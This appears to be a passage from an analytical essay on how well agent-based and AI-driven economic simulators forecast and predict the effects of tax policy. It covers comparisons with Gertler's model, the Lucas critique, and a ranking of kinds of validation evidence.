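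Mi and colleagues compared their economic world model's forecasts with those of a model of workers and retirees that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. Both simulations started in 2014 and used no later data. In 2020 to 2024, the typical error in the level of output was about 2.5% for the economic world model and 3.7% for Gertler's. For consumption, the errors were about 7% and 30%. The economic world model was no better at forecasting annual growth, where the typical error for output was 2.71 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for Gertler's.

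Gertler designed his model to explain the effects of government debt and pensions, so it is not a demanding benchmark for forecasts. A simple autoregression would have been a better choice, since it often forecast more accurately than the agent-based model in the European tests. The team also reports that its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital. But in a year of steady growth, a forecast that assumed the previous year's growth would continue would often be about as accurate.

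Neither model forecast the contraction of 2020, unsurprisingly, since earlier economic data contained no sign of the pandemic. The team then imposed a shock by cutting everyone's hours in 2020 to 92% of what they had planned. Output and consumption fell, and wages and debt relative to GDP rose, as they did in reality. Most of this follows from the shock, since working fewer hours must lower output in the model. The recovery in 2021 is more informative, because the team imposed no shock that year. Output grew by 5.2%, close to the actual 6.1%, but consumption grew by only 3.1%, far below the actual 8.5%.

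The team also simulated heavy government borrowing in the years before 2018, a policy that the United States did not follow. In both models, the borrowing raised consumption and reduced investment by 2020, but output fell by 0.49% in Gertler's model and rose by 0.10% in the economic world model. The two models had nearly the same error in forecasting output growth, so forecast accuracy cannot show which result is right. The historical record cannot show this either, because the policy was never tried.

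In the last experiment, a language model chose tax policies, either directly or after trying out candidates in the simulator. Using the simulator raised GDP in 2025 by 8.89%, or by 10.29% with a pandemic, but the team measured GDP in the same simulator the model had used to choose. The result proves that a planner can find policies that work well in the simulation, which may differ greatly from policies that work in the United States. The gain without a pandemic also came with a 13.3% increase in total hours of work, and the household networks predict hours worst.

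A planner that searches for the best policy can easily exploit a simulator's mistakes. In an extreme example, meant only to test a search method, Meligrana and colleagues let a program adjust 17 parameters of the Austrian model, including tax rates and household behaviour, to maximise growth. Simulated GDP more than doubled within one quarter. The model forecasts Austria well when its parameters stay near their real values, but that doesn't make its results reliable when a search moves the parameters far from those values.

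### Why fitted behaviour can change with the policy

The Lucas critique, which concerns policy changes, applies even to a model that has passed every test on past data. Suppose a government has often cut taxes by $1,000 for a single year. Households prefer steady spending, so they spend about $50 more a year for 20 years. An analyst who fits a rule to these data finds that people spend an extra 5 cents a year for every dollar of a tax cut. The rule also works on held-out years, as long as all tax cuts are temporary.

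Then the government cuts taxes by $1,000 a year permanently. Households can now afford to spend $1,000 more every year, but the fitted rule predicts an increase of only $50. Households still want steady spending, but they now expect lower taxes in the future, and the rule doesn't include that expectation. More data from the years of temporary tax cuts would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong prediction.

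In response to Lucas, many economists turned to models that start from what people want and work out their decisions afresh under each policy. A modeller can likewise retrain reinforcement-learning agents under a new tax. This helps only if the utility function is right and real people adapt as the agents do. If people are slow to notice the tax, a simulation with fully adapted agents will get the short-run response wrong.

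Behaviour copied from data is more likely to mislead when policy changes. Mi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training their networks on how households change over time as well as how they behave at one moment. But incomes in the survey changed for reasons such as promotion, illness or retirement, and people may respond differently to a tax that changes their income by the same amount. The team acknowledges that its comparisons do not identify causes. Agents in the Austrian model adapt to some extent because they keep re-estimating their forecasts, but they use only past values, so they cannot react to a tax that the government has announced for next year.

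Farmer replies that fixed rules don't always break down. People will keep imitating others and learning by trial and error under any tax system, and regulations dictate some decisions, such as how much risk a bank may take. Where behaviour is likely to change, he suggests training agents first under the old policy and then under the new one. He admits that agents can learn in many ways, and that researchers still have to find out which ones resemble human learning. Evidence from real policy changes would help them choose.

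### Four kinds of evidence

Tests of a simulator differ greatly in how much they prove. The following ranking starts with the weakest evidence:

| Evidence | What it can expose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known patterns | A simulator that cannot produce familiar facts | Unequal wealth in JaxMARL-BC, or the Phillips curve in EconAgent |
| Forecasting held-out years | A simulator that fits only the peculiarities of the calibration years | Poledna and colleagues, Meligrana and colleagues, Trott and colleagues, Mi and colleagues |
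| Predicting the effect of a past reform | A simulator that follows trends but misjudges reactions to policy | None of these models for a tax reform |
| Predicting the effect of a new reform | A simulator whose builders were guided by knowing the result | The British pandemic forecast, in part |

Matching known patterns is weak evidence because the modeller knows the patterns while building the simulator, and many different mechanisms can produce them.

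Forecasting held-out years is harder, but how much harder depends on how different they are from the years used for fitting. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with a market in an artificial economy. The planner outperformed the market in all ten training worlds and all five held-out ones, partly because of how the test was built. The held-out worlds largely reused the types of world from training. The planner also knew which industries supplied which, while the firms in the market did not, and in one typical world about 41% of industries had no firm.

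The housing model for Washington DC that Farmer and his co-authors built passed a stricter test. They set the parameters from data on individual households and sales, without looking at the price history they wanted to reproduce. They then ran the model from 1997 to 2010 without correcting it. It produced a housing bubble of roughly the right size, which peaked somewhat too early and too high. The run used actual interest rates and lending practices, so nobody could have made this forecast in 1997. When the team kept lending practices as they were in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared. That result is plausible and important for policy, but it can't be checked against real prices, because lending practices did change.

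Modellers can check such claims against a past reform. They would fit the simulator only to data from before the reform, change only the rules, and compare the predicted effect with an independent estimate. That estimate should come from comparing people the reform affected with similar people it did not, because many other things change in the same year.

The United States cut income taxes in 2018, in the middle of the calibration period for the economic world model. Mi and colleagues could have stopped the calibration at 2017 and then predicted how hours and spending would change among households with large and small tax cuts. A simple elasticity, such as Chetty's 0.33, would be a good benchmark. A simulator that couldn't predict better than this would add little to the analysis of an ordinary tax cut.

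None of the simulators discussed here has passed such a test for a tax reform. Dwarakanath and colleagues came closest. Their simulated households matched real ones in which groups reacted most to an unexpected payment, but not in how strongly they reacted. Predicting a new reform is harder still, because the modeller can't adjust the model after seeing the result. The British forecast met this condition for a lockdown, but it covered only one event and could not separate the effect of the government's rules from that of the pandemic.

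### Whether standard models face the same test

Defenders of agent-based models can reply that hardly any economic model has correctly predicted the effects of a series of new reforms, and that standard models also forecast poorly. All seven institutions in Jaraiz's comparison expected the Austrian economy to grow by about 1% in 2013, but it shrank by 0.3% on the figures he uses there. He also cites research in which DSGE models were no more accurate than simple statistical rules when forecasting more than one quarter ahead.

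Standard models are also hard to calibrate. Farmer notes that economists have only about 300 quarters of data since the Second World War, and that the main series move so closely together that a computer can compress them into about 500 bytes. A typical central-bank model has 40 or 50 parameters to estimate from these data. Many such models now also include households that spend whatever they earn, an assumption as ad hoc as many rules in agent-based models. Agent-based models can also use data on individual households and firms, which provide far more information.

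The reply is fair as far as forecasting goes. Rejecting a simulator for missing the 2020 contraction would be unreasonable, because every standard model missed it too. But equal accuracy is a weak reason to switch to a model that takes more data and labour to build. Farmer himself says it takes a model to beat a model, and that whether agent-based models can outperform standard ones "remains an open question".

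For tax policy, the alternatives to a simulator include microsimulations as well as forecasting models. The elasticities in microsimulations can come from studies of past reforms, evidence that the simulators lack, so an analyst studying a small change in tax rates has good reason to prefer a microsimulation. For a completely new kind of tax, the simulator can at least represent changes that a single elasticity leaves out, such as new prices or new ways of avoiding the tax, but its predictions would be just as untested as the microsimulation's.
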